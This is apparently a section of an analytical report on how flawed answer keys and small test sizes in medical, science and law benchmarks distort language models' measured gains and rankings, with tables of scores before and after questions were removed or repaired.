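The accuracy of those 1,200 keys also seems to have mattered less than one might expect. The team trained separate models on samples from MedQA, MedMCQA and PubMedQA. A program had assigned PubMedQA's training keys by looking for negative wording in the abstracts, with no expert involved. The table gives each model's average over the six tests.

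| Training questions | Average accuracy | Gain over the untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8% | – |
| 1,200 from MedQA | 59.0% | 8.2 |
| 1,200 from MedMCQA | 57.4% | 6.6 |
| 1,200 from PubMedQA | 55.7% | 4.9 |

PubMedQA's machine-made keys produced 60% of the gain that MedQA's licensing-exam keys did. Doubling the sample added nothing for PubMedQA, compared with 0.9 points for MedQA and 1.4 for MedMCQA. The team blames uninformative and noisy questions. But it did not measure how many of the keys were wrong, and PubMedQA's questions were also much easier for the model, so the keys may not be the reason.

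Multiple-choice options can also inflate a model's score. When Nananukul and Kejriwal withheld the options from MedQA, MedMCQA and MedBullets, the average score of twelve models fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. Google's MedGemma 4B, which had extra medical training, scored 85.5% on MedQA with options, almost the same as OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B at 85.3%. Without options, MedGemma scored 43.1% and GPT-OSS scored 62.0%. A gain on multiple-choice questions alone can't rule out that medical training teaches models to exploit the options, though these results don't prove that it does.

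The margins between methods are much smaller. AlphaMed 8B's 76.2% on MedQA is the best in its size class by 0.4 points, or about five questions. The next-best model was trained on another model's worked reasoning. A difference of five questions is too small to show which approach is better, even with an error-free answer key.

### Gains in science and law

The gains on GPQA look large but are measured on very few questions. Chen and colleagues tested HuatuoGPT-o1 on GPQA's genetics and molecular biology questions, running each question five times. The percentages they report are consistent with about 16 genetics questions and 62 molecular biology questions. Reinforcement learning raised the genetics score from 41.2% to 48.8%, which is about one more correct answer. Repeating the questions reduces random variation in the model's answers, but the score still depends on the same small set of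 questions.

AlphaMed 70B's gain of 21.7 points is harder to attribute to error. If its medical subset is the same 78 questions, the margin for chance is about ±14 points, and invalid questions could add up to eight more, based on Epoch AI's estimate for GPQA Diamond. The gain is about as large as the two combined. Rahman and colleagues' small Qwen model gained 16.9 points on GPQA Diamond after training on eight science questions, which is roughly the eight-point bound plus the margin for chance on a 198-question test. Both gains are probably real, though Rahman and colleagues' model must mainly have learned to use knowledge it already had.

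In law, there is no reliable limit on how large the errors could be. Unilaw-R1 was trained mainly on JEC-QA and EvidenceRL on Bar Exam QA, and no one has published an error rate for either set. The Portuguese lawyer's sample is consistent with errors of anywhere from 3 to 28 points, and the two wrong keys in 100 of MMLU's professional law questions are consistent with errors of up to about seven points.

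Small tests also make gains hard to measure. Taiwan's bar questions had almost no detectable wrong keys, but a score of 60% on Liao's 240 questions still has a margin of error of about ±6 points. A five-point gain on a test that small is weak evidence of improvement, even if every key is correct.

### What correction does to scores

Several teams have rescored models after removing or repairing flawed items.

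| Test | Correction | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four medical sets | Removed 125 flagged questions | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 86.8% | 89.6% |
| MedQA | Removed the 7.4% that physicians rejected unanimously | Med-Gemini | 91.1% | 91.8% |
| MedQA | Removed up to 20.9%, by majority vote | Med-Gemini | 91.1% | 92.9% |
| MedCalc-Bench, 887 questions | Replaced the keys | Four leading models | 62.5% to 69.4% | 16 to 23 points higher |
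| Humanity's Last Exam, physics | Removed 86 of 202 questions | GPT-5.6-Sol | 47.3% | 78.7% |
| CMT-Benchmark | Repaired 29 questions, removed one | GPT-5.6-Sol | 61.0% | 87.2% |

The first result in the table is typical of Nananukul and Kejriwal's twelve models, whose scores all rose by two to three points. Some of that rise was inevitable, because 65 of the 125 flagged questions were ones that every model had missed. Removing any 65 such questions would have raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's score by 1.9 points, whether or not they were flawed. The rise shows how much the flagged questions had lowered the models' scores, but it isn't evidence that the flags were right.

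The same weakness is more serious in the physics result, because Ansari and colleagues reviewed only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt. Deleting 86 questions on which a model scores close to zero will raise its average a lot. Two other models provide a partial check, since the questions weren't chosen based on those models' failures. After the deletion, Claude Fable 5 rose from 47.0% to 75.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 41.0% to 64.9%. All three models therefore had trouble matching the answer keys on these questions, which is consistent with flawed keys but also with very difficult physics.

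CMT-Benchmark gives better evidence because the reviewers kept 49 of its 50 questions and the marking method stayed the same. After they repaired the faulty questions, for example by stating a missing assumption, GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose by 26 points. The repairs might have made some questions easier, although the reviewers say they avoided simplifying the task.

Ye and colleagues replaced the answer keys in MedCalc-Bench with recomputed ones and kept the questions. A model that gave every recomputed answer would have scored 67.8% on the original keys. The leading models were already close to that score, and one was above it at 69.4%, so it must have matched some of the disputed original keys.

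The increase of 16 to 23 points may be somewhat too high. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced most of the new keys using the same kinds of tools that the models had during the test, and the models may have interpreted ambiguous notes the same way it did.

### Why the order usually survives

Removing the 125 medical questions changed every score but barely changed the ranking. The accuracy formula explains this. The measured gap between two models is

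(1 − *e*) × the gap on sound questions + *e* × the gap in agreement with the wrong keys.

If both models agree with the wrong keys equally often, the second term is zero. The measured gap is then smaller than the real one, but the better model still scores higher. The order can reverse only if the weaker model agrees with the wrong keys more often, by enough to outweigh its real deficit.

The one change in the medical ranking was of this kind. DeepSeek V4 Pro and V4 Flash had tied at 86.83%. After the flagged questions were removed, V4 Flash had 89.87% and V4 Pro 89.56%. From those percentages, one can calculate that V4 Pro had matched 28 of the 125 flagged keys and V4 Flash only 19. That difference of nine questions broke the tie, but it could not have moved either model past one that was two percentage points away.

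When more of a test's questions are flawed, the gaps between scores become misleading. On the physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5.6-Sol led Gemini 3.1 Pro by 6.3 points before the audit and 13.8 after it. The ranking stayed the same, but the original gap was less than half as large as the corrected one. Flawed questions would shrink a measured training gain in the same way. If 43% of a test's questions are flawed and a model's agreement with their keys stays the same, a real improvement of ten points is measured as 5.7.

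The models' ranking changed in two of the six physics sets. On PHYBench, GPT-5.6-Sol rose from last of the three models to first, and its score from 26.5% to 90.2%, mostly because the original marking program had rejected correct answers written in a different form. Such a fault can affect some models much more than others, because models tend to write expressions differently.

On UGPhysics, where most of the faults were in the questions or keys, GPT-5.6-Sol overtook Gemini 3.1 Pro by 1.2 points after the audit. The new ranking is no more reliable than the old one, because the lead is about one question of the 82 that remained and the audit removed only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed.

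### The top of the MedQA table

Vals AI no longer runs MedQA on new models because the scores have stopped rising. In its last table, from April 2026, OpenAI's o1 leads with 96.52%, followed by GPT 5.1 with 96.38% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with 96.37%. The first and third scores differ by 0.15 points, or three questions in 2,000, which is smaller than the margin for chance of about ±0.8 points. The table is also hard to read as a ranking of medical ability because o1, a 2024 model, places above GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

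The prompt and the choice of questions affect scores by more than the gap between the leading models. In Liu, Liu and Wright's study, o1 missed 63 of the 1,273 official test questions and scored 95.1%, 1.5 points below its leaderboard score.

The top models also score too high to be missing all the flawed questions. A model that scores 96.5% misses 3.5% of the test. If physicians would reject 7.4% of the questions, as they did in the official test set, the model must match the key on at least 53% of the rejected ones, even if it never misses a sound question. If it gets 98% of the sound questions right, it must match the key on about 78% of the rejected ones.

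These figures are based on the assumption that Vals AI's 2,000 questions are flawed at the same rate as those in the official test. The official test has only 1,273 questions, so at least 727 of Vals AI's must come from the training or development parts of MedQA. A developer that trained on those parts would have an advantage on Vals AI's set. On the official test, the best score among Nananukul and Kejriwal's models is 94.66%, which requires matching the answer key on only 26 of the 94 rejected questions.

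A model that matches the answer key on a rejected question is often not making a mistake. In more than half of the rejected questions, the physicians objected that information was missing, so the key may well be right. A model can sometimes infer the answer from the rest of the case or guess which option the examiner wanted. A model could also be right about a specialist question that the primary care physicians rejected.

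A model that matched every key except the 2.9% that are probably wrong would score 97.1%. All the leading models score below that, so their scores don't prove that any of them has learned a wrong key. But they surely miss some questions with correct keys too, which means they probably match some of the wrong keys, as Med-Gemini did.

Memorisation is another possible reason, though Nananukul and Kejriwal found little sign of it in one test. They gave twelve models the first half of 180 medical questions, named the dataset, and asked for the exact continuation. Only 10 of the 2,160 attempts came close to the original wording. This doesn't rule out memorisation, because a model can remember an answer without being able to reproduce the question.

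Harder versions of the MedQA questions reveal differences between models that score the same on the original. GPT-5.6 Luna and Qwen 3.7 Plus both score 94.66% on the official test, but without the answer options, GPT-5.6 Luna scores 76.5% and Qwen 3.7 Plus scores 70.2%.
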